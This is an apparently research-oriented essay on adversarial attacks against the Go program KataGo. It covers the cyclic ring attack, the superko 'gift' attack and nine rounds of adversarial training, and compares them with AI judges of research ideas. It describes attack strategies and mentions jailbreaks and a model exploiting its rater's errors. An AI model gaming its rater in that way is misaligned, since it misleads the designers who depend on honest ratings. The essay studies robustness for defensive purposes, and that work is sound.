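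Sequences of unlikely moves take far more visits to find. Suppose a refutation needs two unlikely moves with an obvious reply between them, and each of the two has a prior of 1% and looks 0.1 worse than the alternatives. The search tries the first after a hundred visits. It tries the second only after the position where that move is available has had about a hundred visits of its own, which takes a million visits in total. With three such moves, the total is about $10^{14}$. If the moves looked no worse than the alternatives, the search would divide its visits according to the priors, and one visit in a million would follow all three. So the value network strongly influences which lines the search explores.

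KataGo version 1.16.4 has an experimental feature, off by default, that helps it find moves it overlooked. If a user steps forward through a line and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, it keeps that information. When the user steps back, the search is much more likely to find the move from the earlier position. The user still has to know or guess which line to follow.

### When the search reaches the right line

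The search can also follow the right line and still get the wrong answer, because it stops before the capture and the value network scores the last position as won. In a ring position, nearly every visit ends this way. Suppose 1,000 visits have followed one of KataGo's moves. If 990 of them end in positions that the network scores at 99% and ten reach the capture, which scores 1%, the move's average score is still 98%.

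Once some visits have reached the capture, PUCT sends more after them, because it favors the opponent moves that are worst for KataGo. The average value of the KataGo move that led there then falls quickly. But the search may switch to another move that ignores the ring, which still scores around 99% because the search hasn't yet reached the capture that follows it. The move that would save the ring also scores about 99%, so it doesn't stand out until the search has refuted the more probable alternatives one by one. KataGo can also make threats that the opponent has to answer, which delay the capture without changing the result.

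The passing attack needed far less search to stop: 32 visits per move were enough.

### What millions of visits bought

The original cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million visits, and 72% at ten million. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two higher settings, so the margin of error is more than ten points either way. The difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the overall decline from 97.3% is too large to be.

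KataGo still lost most of the games when it used ten million visits per move, more than 16,000 times as many as the adversary. That search takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware and is about a hundred times larger than the searches ELF OpenGo used against professionals.

The adversary's lower win rates don't prove that longer search improves KataGo's judgment of rings. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo may also form fewer rings when it searches longer.

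To separate these effects, the team collected positions from games that KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier, weaker version of the adversary. Pelrine picked ten in which KataGo had its last chance to win and the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. The team then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first. They did the same with six positions in which the capture was only three moves away.

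| Visits | Ten last-chance positions: winning move found | Six three-move traps: winning move found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

Longer search improves KataGo's judgment, but slowly. Even with the capture three moves away, KataGo solved none of the six traps with 5,000 visits. It needed between one million and 2.5 million visits to solve all six.

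An adversary can respond by setting deeper traps. The fully trained version had practised against longer searches. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games at 1,600 visits. Each average comes from 25 games, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. Five positions are too few to establish a rate, but a billion visits is about a hundred times more than programs typically use in tournaments against each other. Wang and colleagues concluded that search is useful for reducing these errors but won't remove them without a revolution in hardware.

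### Checking KataGo against perfect play

Outside the ring attacks, it's usually hard to say whether a longer search has improved a move, because nobody knows the correct move. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) avoids this problem by using endgames that a computer can solve exactly. In these positions, safe stones divide the board into separate small areas. The solver analyses each area on its own, then combines the results to find every winning move.

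The hardest set had 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play. A strong 18-block KataGo network chose a winning move 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% with 100 visits. Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400, and the success rate rose at first, then fell. Each problem accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so the decline may involve only a few positions.

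In one of these positions, slightly modified to suit the solver, four moves win. KataGo settled on one of them after about 1,600 visits, but with more search its estimate for that move dropped and it switched to a losing move. Its estimates were high for both winning and losing moves and did not distinguish between them. In another problem, only one move wins. KataGo's estimate for it rose and then fell, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further visits went to a losing move that the policy network had initially rated as unlikely.

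This second case isn't a confident misjudgment, because KataGo rated every move below 40%, judging a winnable game to be probably lost. The endgame errors are also much smaller than misjudging a ring, since they often involve choosing between captures of nearly equal value. But they show that more search can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Husna and Müller cite an earlier study of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which also found endgames where a small search changed the network's correct first choice.

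KataGo did better on easier endgames. The researchers had the solver play out some of the problems perfectly and used the positions that arose as new starting points. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games it played against the solver from these positions.

### Does KataGo know when it is unsure?

Even if longer search can't reliably correct an error, a warning would be useful. A program that could detect when its estimate was unreliable could search longer in those positions, play a safe defensive move, or flag them for a person to review.

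KataGo's network already outputs estimates of its own uncertainty about its winning probability and predicted score. According to the release notes, the analysis engine now reports these estimates as `rawStWrError` and `rawStScoreError`. The notes mention no test of them on rings or any other position known to fool the program.

This signal may not help much with rings. If KataGo learns to estimate its error from self-play, the estimate will be high in the kinds of position where its evaluations were unreliable during self-play, such as complicated fights. Self-play rarely produces large rings and probably often mislabels them, so the estimated error would be low for large rings even though KataGo misjudges them.

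The same difficulty affects attempts to use uncertainty during training. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (2025) proposes starting extra self-play variations from highly uncertain positions, as measured by the "label change rate". The method is meant to speed up training, not to defend against attacks. If both copies of a program miss the capture in every variation, the same side keeps winning and the label doesn't change, so the position would score as low in uncertainty on a measure of this kind.

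### Asking several networks

Another possible warning is disagreement. One could run several networks on the same position and distrust the result when their estimates differ widely. Write network $i$'s estimate as

$$v_i = t + b + e_i$$

where $t$ is the true value, $b$ is the error that all the networks share, and $e_i$ is that network's own error. The spread of the estimates depends only on the $e_i$. Averaging many networks makes these errors mostly cancel, but it leaves $b$ unchanged however many networks take part. If five networks all put the chance of winning at about 99% in a lost position, they give a false answer and no warning.

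Different Go programs seem to share the error about rings. Wu's informal tests found it in several separately trained programs, and the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built had it too, despite its different structure. None of these experiments were designed to test whether disagreement between programs can warn of an error, but they suggest that several such programs would often agree that a doomed ring was safe.

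A panel might do better on other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against KataGo's newest network and another against a much older one, and each played better against the network it had trained against. They concluded that different versions of KataGo have weaknesses of their own. This is only indirect evidence that the versions would disagree in their estimates, because a network can escape a trap through its style of play without recognising the trap.

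A network trained on rings should evaluate them very differently from one that wasn't. That difference would be a good warning sign, but someone has to discover the problem before training such a network.

At the start of each search, KataGo also feeds the network rotated and reflected copies of the position and averages the move probabilities. This reduces errors that depend on the board's orientation, but a ring of stones keeps its shape when rotated or reflected, so an error caused by that shape would remain.

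### Looking for contradictions

You can sometimes tell that a program is wrong without knowing the right answer. If two positions must have the same value and the program gives them very different ones, at least one estimate is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to chess programs that play far better than any human.

They used four checks on Leela Chess Zero, normally with 400 visits per position:

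- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights shouldn't change its value.
- Swapping the two players' positions shouldn't change the value for the player to move.
- When a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the value.
- Playing the program's own recommended move should leave its estimate roughly the same.

The chess program Leela was consistent most of the time. On a scale from −1 to +1, its estimates for a board and a rotated or reflected copy differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 of 200,000 randomly generated positions. Its estimates before and after its own recommended move differed by that much in 0.03% of 400,000 positions from real games. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force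 checkmate.

Increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 visits, reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest contradictions. At 1,600 visits, it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Random tests can therefore make a program look more reliable than it will be when someone is looking for its weaknesses.

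The study didn't cover Go, so it doesn't show how these checks would perform on rings. Most would probably miss the error. A program that wrongly judges a ring safe in every orientation is still consistent. KataGo would also pass the recommended-move check for most of a ring attack, since its estimate stays above 99% from one move to the next. The check would detect a contradiction when the estimate collapsed, but by then the ring usually can't be saved. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing such checks doesn't show that a program is free of errors.

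One consistency check does expose the ring error. Wang and colleagues built two nearly identical boards by hand, one with a closed ring and one with the ring broken, and many versions of KataGo's network fail the check. But the team already suspected that closed rings were the problem when they designed it.

Finding such pairs automatically in Go is harder than rotating a chessboard, because changing a single stone can reverse the result, so the program needs a way to identify harmless changes. The researchers who fooled KataGo by adding two meaningless stones had KataGo itself run a longer search of 800 visits to check that the stones had barely changed its winning chances. This check works when the longer search judges the position correctly, but on a ring the longer search is likely to make the same mistake as the program it is checking.

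## Did training on the failures remove them?

Searching longer and checking for contradictions leave the network unchanged. The more direct repair is to train it on the positions it gets wrong, as Wu had done for the flying dagger and problem 120. KataGo's training run began to do this for rings in December 2022. According to Tseng and colleagues, it started 0.08% of its self-play games from seeded positions, which are positions chosen for the program to learn from. The first were written by hand and followed the cyclic adversary's strategy. Online players then found other kinds of ring that fooled KataGo, and as these were added, the share of games started from seeded positions rose to a few tenths of a percent.

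Seeding produces more games with rings, because two copies of the program play on from a ring that neither would have built. The labels take longer to improve, since they are right only if both copies play the fight correctly. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu said the newest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions not many moves from the capture, and that the learning would have to "propagate backward" through successive networks. Once a network correctly evaluates a ring with two liberties left as lost, a search that starts a few moves earlier can use that evaluation to choose its moves. Those games then end with the right result, and the next network can learn to detect the danger a little sooner. Wu thought the network at that point was still quite exploitable by anyone who made the loss inevitable long before the capture.

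The original attack soon stopped working. FAR AI reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without any search, beat the cyclic adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games. In Tseng and colleagues' tests, a defended version of KataGo never lost to that adversary.

### The ring attack comes back

Wang and colleagues then trained the cyclic adversary further against the May 2023 network, and it started winning again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later networks. The table shows how often each attacker won, with the original result for comparison.

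| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before seeding | Original cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic adversary | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" adversary | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |

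The 47% and 65% came from different attackers, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. But the December 2023 network had more than twice as much training on rings as the May 2023 one, and a new attacker still beat it in most games.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. This adversary gets KataGo to build an oblong ring that is larger than the original kind. It won more than half its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move, about a thousand times the 64 visits at which they estimate the December network becomes superhuman. A human expert could also reproduce the attacks on these networks by hand.

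Seeding did make KataGo harder to beat. None of the new attackers matched the original attacker's 97.3% win rate, and Tseng and colleagues think the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

### The gift attack

The "gift" adversary in the table exploits superko, the rule against recreating an earlier position, rather than using rings. KataGo places a second stone beside one it already has, although the adversary can then capture both by playing a single stone. Normally, KataGo could take that stone back at once, but here that would recreate the position from before KataGo added its second stone, so superko forbids it. The adversary sets up the position so that this exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life, and KataGo loses the game.

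Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift wouldn't help KataGo even if the recapture were legal. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks moves that superko forbids. But when KataGo offers the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so the input doesn't mark it yet.

Wu explained the mistake in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. The same shape comes up reasonably often in real games, usually with the stones played in a different order. Recapturing then doesn't repeat an earlier board, so the shape is harmless. A milder version of superko allows a repeated board if it is the other player's turn. When Wu switched between versions of the rule in the gift positions, the network's predictions didn't change. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from the vast majority of positions, where the version of superko makes no difference.

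The gift attack therefore resembles the ring attack in that the network relies on a pattern that is nearly always right and applies it to a rare exception. But the gift attack is much shallower. Wu described it as a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and value networks, which a search can correct more easily than a misjudged ring. Tseng and colleagues also found that it is less effective against long searches than the ring attacks are.

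The researchers found it by starting from an early version of the cyclic adversary, saved when it could first beat KataGo without search and didn't yet specialise in rings. They hoped this would encourage exploration. Training used 6% as much computation as KataGo's own training. Further training of an adversary that already specialises in rings is unlikely to produce a different kind of attack, so the other ring attacks in the table don't show that rings were the only serious weakness left.

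### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu kept the share of seeded games small, and KataGo had to remain strong in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues tested what happened when they put resistance to attack first and kept repairing the program after each new attack. They started with the KataGo network and the cyclic adversary from the original experiments, and trained the two in turn.

In each round, the victim first trained to resist the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved victim until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached its compute limit. Learning from whole games against an adversary takes more games than learning from seeded positions, but doesn't require someone who understands Go to choose the positions.

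The defence worked well against attacks the victim had trained on. At 256 visits per move, each new victim soon beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time. With at least 16 visits, it typically beat all the earlier adversaries too, because its training data still included games from every previous round. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries play ordinary Go badly.

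After nine rounds, the final adversary still won 42% of its games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. Every adversary in the series attacked a ring. The rings and the groups inside them varied in size and location, and the ninth adversary tended to use a very small inner group. Training against one variant largely failed to prepare the victim for the next, although Tseng and colleagues say that the differences are subtle to a human and that some variants aren't much harder to defend against than others.

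Some rounds looked more successful than they were. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, but the ninth beat all the victims, including those three, even when the victims searched heavily. The researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe, because the attacker may be at fault.

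### Attacking the final victim from outside

An adversary that takes part in all nine rounds learns alongside the victim, so Tseng and colleagues also tested the defence against an outsider. They trained a new adversary against only the final victim, again starting from the early adversary that hadn't yet settled on rings. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. It too found a ring attack, the one that threatens to cut bamboo joints. Because it didn't start out specialised in rings, the fact that it found one is better evidence that rings were still a major weakness after nine rounds.

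At 4,096 visits, this attacker won only 4% of its games, and more training didn't help. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's project site, describes the victim as easy to attack until it uses a lot of search. The team also tried an outside attacker that started from the finished cyclic adversary. It found another ring attack, but that also failed against longer searches. The original adversary, by contrast, had quickly progressed from beating the undefended KataGo when KataGo used little search to beating it when it used a lot.

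Nine rounds of training therefore protected the victim against outsiders when it searched heavily, but surprisingly little when it searched less. At 256 visits, the outsider was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, and it reached that level sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

### Who has the advantage?

FAR AI found that defending against any fixed attack was "quick and easy". Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. The ninth adversary used 26% as much computation as its victim, whereas Wang and colleagues put the original attack at 14%. So finding an attack that works against heavy search seems to take more computation than it did before.

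Tseng and colleagues nevertheless think attackers have the advantage. This is consistent with the effort each round takes, because a defender has to deal with every variant, including undiscovered ones, while an attacker needs only one that works. The attacker can also wait until the defender has finished training.

How much the remaining weakness matters depends on what the user needs. A player reviewing ordinary games will rarely meet one of these positions, and the repairs have made a mistake less likely when one comes up. But the repairs aren't enough for someone who needs a program that no opponent can reliably beat. They also don't meet another standard, set by Tseng and colleagues, that a program should not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid.

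### Why the lesson carries over so poorly

Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* gives a plausible reason why each repair covers so little. Ring fights differ in many ways. The ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both. Ko can complicate the fight, and there can be a ring within the ring. Wu lists about ten such features, and even if each had only two possible values, there would be about 1,000 kinds of ring fight.

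An adversary finds one or two kinds of ring that work and keeps using them, because nothing in its training rewards it for finding more. Training the victim on the adversary's games therefore covers only those kinds. Ordinary races between large groups are as varied as rings, but self-play produces them all the time. Wu thinks the network applies too little of what it learns from these races to rings.

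In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu described another rule of thumb that fails on rings, one that players use to spot false eyes. A false eye is a point that looks like an eye but doesn't help a group live, usually because the opponent can force its owner to fill it. By this rule, an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But when a group loops back on itself, its stones can be connected around the far side, and two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. Players call this a two-headed dragon.

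Correcting how the network counts a ring's liberties wouldn't necessarily correct how it judges the ring's eyes. A two-headed dragon can confuse people too, but Wu said they usually understand it fairly quickly once someone explains it. A network has to train on enough examples, in enough combinations, to become mostly right.

The results of the nine rounds fit this account. If the victim had learned a general method for judging groups, such as counting liberties exactly, changing the inner group's shape shouldn't have mattered so much. The victim seems more likely to have learned corrections for the kinds of ring it had seen. Nobody appears to have checked this by examining the final victim's internal numbers.

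### Proposals for a better defence

Blocking a single attack takes little compute, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. The main obstacle is the compute needed to find the attacks. Latent adversarial training might reduce it by changing the numbers inside a network to provoke a failure, instead of searching for a sequence of moves that provokes one. If this worked, a defender could train on many more kinds of failure with the same compute.

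They also propose training on a population of strategies, not just on copies of one program. One method, PSRO, keeps a growing collection of strategies and trains each new one against a mixture of the existing ones. A strategy that captures rings could stay in the collection even if it were poor at everything else, so later strategies would have to deal with it. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a different method that aims directly at play no opponent can exploit. It works even though Stratego's tree of possible moves is 10<sup>175</sup> times larger than Go's.

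These methods might discover ring attacks without anyone pointing them out, which Wu's seeded positions can't do. But Tseng and colleagues only suggest the methods and didn't test them. A population could also share a blind spot if none of its members happened to try the right sequence.

Their last suggestion is to keep updating the victim while an adversary is still learning to beat it. This could work for a program on a server that its owner controls. It wouldn't protect a downloaded copy, because an attacker can keep that copy unchanged while training an adversary against it.

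Another option is to change the network's structure. In a 2025 conference paper, Ju and colleagues tested their mixed network on 24 of the cyclic adversary's games, which Wang and colleagues had provided. The measured chance of a successful attack was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. Both networks had learned from human games, so the improvement didn't depend on seeded positions. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer had also done well against the original adversary, but it lost most of its games to an adversary trained against it.

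### Where KataGo stands in 2026

The most recent assessment by someone who works on the program comes from Wu's interview, which Go Magic published on 23 March 2026. The conversation may have taken place earlier, because the interviewer refers to the attack research as a year or two old. Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He credited the examples that people had added by hand, an approach he said "mostly works okay". But he called the underlying research problem unsolved, because the network will still fail on some particular combination of a large enough ring and other features.

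He described a similar result on the 9×9 board. The general KataGo network's evaluations kept changing there, so he trained a copy for a few more months on 9×9 alone, including many positions it had misjudged. The copy became much better, but it still gives questionable evaluations in many side variations, often with a winning chance of around 70%. An estimate of 70% at least indicates uncertainty, unlike a 99% estimate for a ring that is going to be captured.

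KataGo has continued to train since the last published attacks. Its training site announced a very strong new large network on 8 April 2026 and said the run was starting to use it for self-play. In July 2026, this was the strongest network with a reliable rating, and volunteers were producing about 133,000 training games a week. If 0.3% of those still started from ring positions, that would be about 400 a week. KataGo's ratings come only from matches between its own networks, so they can't show whether that is enough to remove the weakness.

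KataGo has also started to move from convolutional networks to transformers. In May 2026, the release notes for version 1.16.5 listed experimental support for training transformers, although the main program couldn't run them yet. Later that year, the review service AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that it had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network. It promised stronger analysis with "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but it sells this analysis and gave no results for rings. The new design may well help with ordinary reading, but the earlier transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that it fixes rings.

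As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an attack trained against a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. The 56% win rate at 65,536 visits therefore describes a network more than two years old. An amateur who copies the original attack will probably find the current networks much harder to beat. A new adversary trained against one of them would probably still find a ring that works, at least against moderate search, since this has happened after every published repair. Only a new test could show how often it would win or how much compute its training would take.

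## How far does the comparison between Go judgment and research judgment hold?

The comparison assumes that research taste is a kind of prediction, which a model can learn from feedback much as a value network learns to judge Go positions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, came close to claiming this in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, released on 25 November 2025. AI systems that learn to solve long problems by trial and error usually get a single grade at the end. Sutskever said a value function could give them feedback sooner. If a system spends a thousand steps on one approach to a maths problem and concludes it is unpromising, it can learn right away to avoid that approach in similar situations.

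Patel objected that there are so many possible half-finished attempts that it may be hard to learn what each is worth. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He said it might be difficult, but there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

Sutskever expects AI systems to learn value functions, but he talked about research taste differently. He described it as an aesthetic, a search for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. He said these give a researcher a "top-down belief" that sustains the work when experiments contradict it. He didn't describe his own taste as a forecast based on past results.

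In the essay *Reinforcement learning, agency, and taste*, a mathematician who has worked on language models defines taste as the ability to judge whether long, uncertain projects will succeed, and argues that people learn it from noisy and partial feedback. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI systems to automate coding first and research taste later. If AI systems then start improving their own software at an accelerating rate, the group expects better taste to be the main cause. Its definition of taste also includes choosing and interpreting experiments, and it measures improvement by how much more value a project gets per experiment. Because this measure is an average, a judge could score well on it and still have a serious blind spot.

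### The argument in steps

The argument from Go to research runs as follows:

1. A value network that learned from the exact results of tens of millions of games is still confidently wrong about a class of positions that was rare in those games.
2. A judge of research ideas has fewer results to learn from, and they arrive later and are noisier.
3. Novel directions are the ones for which the judge has few examples.
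4. A learned judge will therefore be confidently wrong about some novel directions, and its average accuracy won't show it.

The second step is easy to support for people. Chris Olah, an AI researcher, points out in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. At five a year, a researcher would get 150 in a 30-year career, while the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from 56.6 million games. Olah suggests that researchers get faster feedback by asking a mentor to rate their ideas, or by watching what happens when someone else tries one. He expects this feedback to be worse than the feedback from doing the work. A model can read papers to learn from far more projects than a person can. But a paper's reception is also only a proxy for its worth, and ideas that nobody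 tried have no results.

However, noisier labels alone should make a judge more cautious, not confidently wrong. If half the ideas of a certain kind have failed, the judge's best estimate for the next one is 50%. KataGo's false certainty about rings probably came from a rule it had learned on other groups, along with wrong labels. A research judge would need a similar fault, such as a rule of thumb that works on familiar ideas but gives a clear, wrong answer on a new one. This seems likely to happen sometimes, but the scarcity of research labels doesn't prove it.

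Go may also be unusually hard in some ways. One liberty can reverse the result of a game, whereas a small change to a research plan probably doesn't often make a great idea worthless. A research judge can also learn from other people's results instead of from games against a copy of itself, as Go programs do. So research judgment won't necessarily be worse than Go judgment just because its data is worse.

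The last step, about average accuracy, is the most secure. As with rings in Go, if only 1% of the test ideas are unfamiliar, a judge that gets all of them wrong loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy.

### Selection finds errors without an attacker

KataGo rarely loses to rings unless an opponent sets out to create them, and research problems don't come from an opponent trying to fool whoever is judging them. One could therefore argue that we can learn little about research from the ring attacks.

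But choosing the best-looking idea from a long list partly selects for the judge's errors, as an attacker would. An idea can get a high score because it is good or because the judge overrated it, so ideas near the top of the list are much more likely to be overrated than ideas in general.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 ideas, whose true worth follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score for an idea is its true worth plus a random error. For 990 familiar ideas the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and for 10 unfamiliar ones it has a standard deviation of 3. The errors average zero in both groups, so the judge has no general bias for or against unfamiliar ideas. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error, an idea with score $s$ has an expected true worth of

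$$E[\text{worth} \mid s] = \frac{s}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The table shows what happens to the best-scoring idea in each group.

| | 990 familiar ideas | 10 unfamiliar ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the judge's error | 0.5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 1.12 | 3.16 |
| Average score of the best-scoring idea | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Share of the score that reflects true worth | 80% | 10% |
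| Average true worth of that idea | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The best-scoring unfamiliar idea looks better than the best familiar one but is worth much less. Someone who picks the highest-scoring idea on the list will choose an unfamiliar one about three times in four, although such ideas make up only 1% of the list. Their pick will be worth about 1.2 on average.

A judge with a measure of its own error would use the formula to discount the scores. Of the two leading ideas, the familiar one would then score 2.9 and the other 0.5, so the judge would choose the familiar one. Discounting more than doubles the average value of the chosen idea, without any new information about the ideas.

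*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. In its simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, the disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Smith and Winkler recommend discounting estimates with the kind of Bayesian calculation used above, which they call "disciplined skepticism".

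When every estimate is equally noisy, the curse doesn't have to lead to a bad choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), describing the problem as an overly optimistic estimate of what the chosen options will deliver. The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others, as in the example of the 1,000 ideas. A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* credits Denrell and Liu (2012) with showing that taking the top estimate can then predictably select the wrong option. Similarly, *A normative theory of luck* describes how, with enough competing firms, the winner is likely to be the one whose performance varies most, even if its average performance is poor.

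Discounting only helps if the judge can identify which of its scores are unreliable. If it assumes an error of 0.5 for every idea, it will keep 80% of the unfamiliar idea's score of 4.9 and estimate the idea's worth at 3.9 instead of 0.5. The Go evidence is discouraging because a network that learns to estimate its own error from self-play is unlikely to estimate a large error on rings.

The example also treats the ten errors as independent, but a confident misjudgment affects a whole class in the same way. If all ten unfamiliar ideas shared one error, the judge would rank them correctly among themselves but place the whole group too high or too low. One of them would then top the list about one time in four instead of three in four. But when one did, the group's runners-up would probably look good too, which would seem to confirm the choice.

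Selection is still a weaker test than an attack. It can only find errors on ideas already on the list, while the cyclic adversary learned to create the positions it needed. The difference shrinks if an AI system also generates the ideas and learns from the judge's scores. Gleave and colleagues warn about training one model on another's ratings. The model being trained can get higher ratings by exploiting the rater's errors than by doing what its designers wanted. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, since the training rewards whatever scores well.

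### Good ideas that nobody tries

An error of the same size can also make a good idea look bad. Suppose one of the 1,000 ideas is worth 3, which puts it among the best few, and the lab only considers ideas in the top tenth by score, where the cutoff is about 1.4. The judge will score the idea below that cutoff about one time in a thousand if it is familiar, but 30% of the time if it is unfamiliar.

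Rejecting a good research idea resembles overlooking a good move in Go. This mistake is harder to discover than overrating an idea, because a lab that pursues an overrated idea eventually gets disappointing results, while a rejected idea produces no results at all. If the judge then learns only from projects it approved, its training data will never include the good idea it rejected, which would bring back the main problem with self-play.

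Discounting makes this second error more likely. In the example, an unfamiliar idea would need a score of about 29 to beat the best familiar one after the discount, which will almost never happen. Assuming unfamiliar ideas are no better on average, that is the right policy for choosing one idea to back, but the lab never learns anything about unfamiliar ideas. The unfamiliar idea with a score of 4.9 has a much wider range of possible values than its familiar rival, so the lab would learn more from a small test of it.

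The loss could be large if important discoveries tend to look wrong beforehand. *Reinforcement learning, agency, and taste* argues that the ability to disagree with the prevailing view distinguishes great taste. Its example is Einstein, who kept two successful physical theories that seemed to conflict and gave up universal time, which people had long taken as self-evident. A judge trained on earlier physics would probably have rated this the worst option available. However, famous successes are a biased sample, because most of the wrong ideas that contradicted accepted physics are forgotten.

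### When average strength is enough

A lab that runs many projects may not mind being wrong about a few. In the example, if the lab funds the 100 ideas with the highest scores instead of only the top one, about three of them will be unfamiliar. The average worth of the 100 is then about 1.54, which is about 2% below the 1.57 it would have been if the judge had discounted its scores properly. When the lab funds only the top idea, the same errors cut the value by more than half.

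Go players who review their games with KataGo rely on average strength in the same way. After the later attacks, Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* discussed whether it still made sense to call such programs superhuman. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, said his team had begun calling them "typically superhuman". Wu said strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

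Whether the average is enough for research depends on how value is distributed. The example uses a normal distribution, in which no single idea is worth vastly more than the rest. Suppose one novel direction is worth as much as a thousand ordinary projects combined. A judge that is right about the thousand projects but rejects the novel direction is 99.9% accurate, yet loses half the available value. For someone looking for occasional breakthroughs, the rare errors could therefore matter more than the average.

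Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers can't fix this problem in a simple domain like Go, there seems "little prospect" of soon fixing similar problems in language models, such as jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a chatbot to produce harmful material it was trained to withhold. Gleave and colleagues had earlier argued that worst-case robustness lags behind average-case capability, and warned that capable systems may fail in unexpected ways simply because the world always differs from the training data.

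That last warning comes closest to a claim about novel directions, but the evidence for it comes mostly from deliberate attacks. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist who wasn't part of the team, was more cautious about what the attacks imply for AI that surpasses people generally. He thought they mainly showed that we don't fully understand the systems we build today.

### Broad knowledge and reasoning in words

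A Go network is trained only on Go, and it can't check an odd estimate against the definition of a liberty. A language model is trained on text from many fields and can reason in words. It can compare a strange research proposal with a precedent from another field, list the assumptions that have to hold, and check whether its first impression depends on one of them. It may also flag the idea as unusual. An amateur Go player reasons in a similar way when counting the liberties of an unfamiliar ring of stones.

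This is a real difference, and it should reduce the number of ideas for which the model has no relevant examples. But the amateur can use an exact rule, and research has no such rule for deciding whether an idea is promising. In the LessWrong thread where Wu explained his hypothesis about counting, another commenter pointed out that KataGo's network apparently failed to learn even the concept of liberties exactly, although the concept seems clear and the rules of Go are simple. "Promising" is much vaguer, so a model could more easily learn something similar instead, such as resemblance to past successes.

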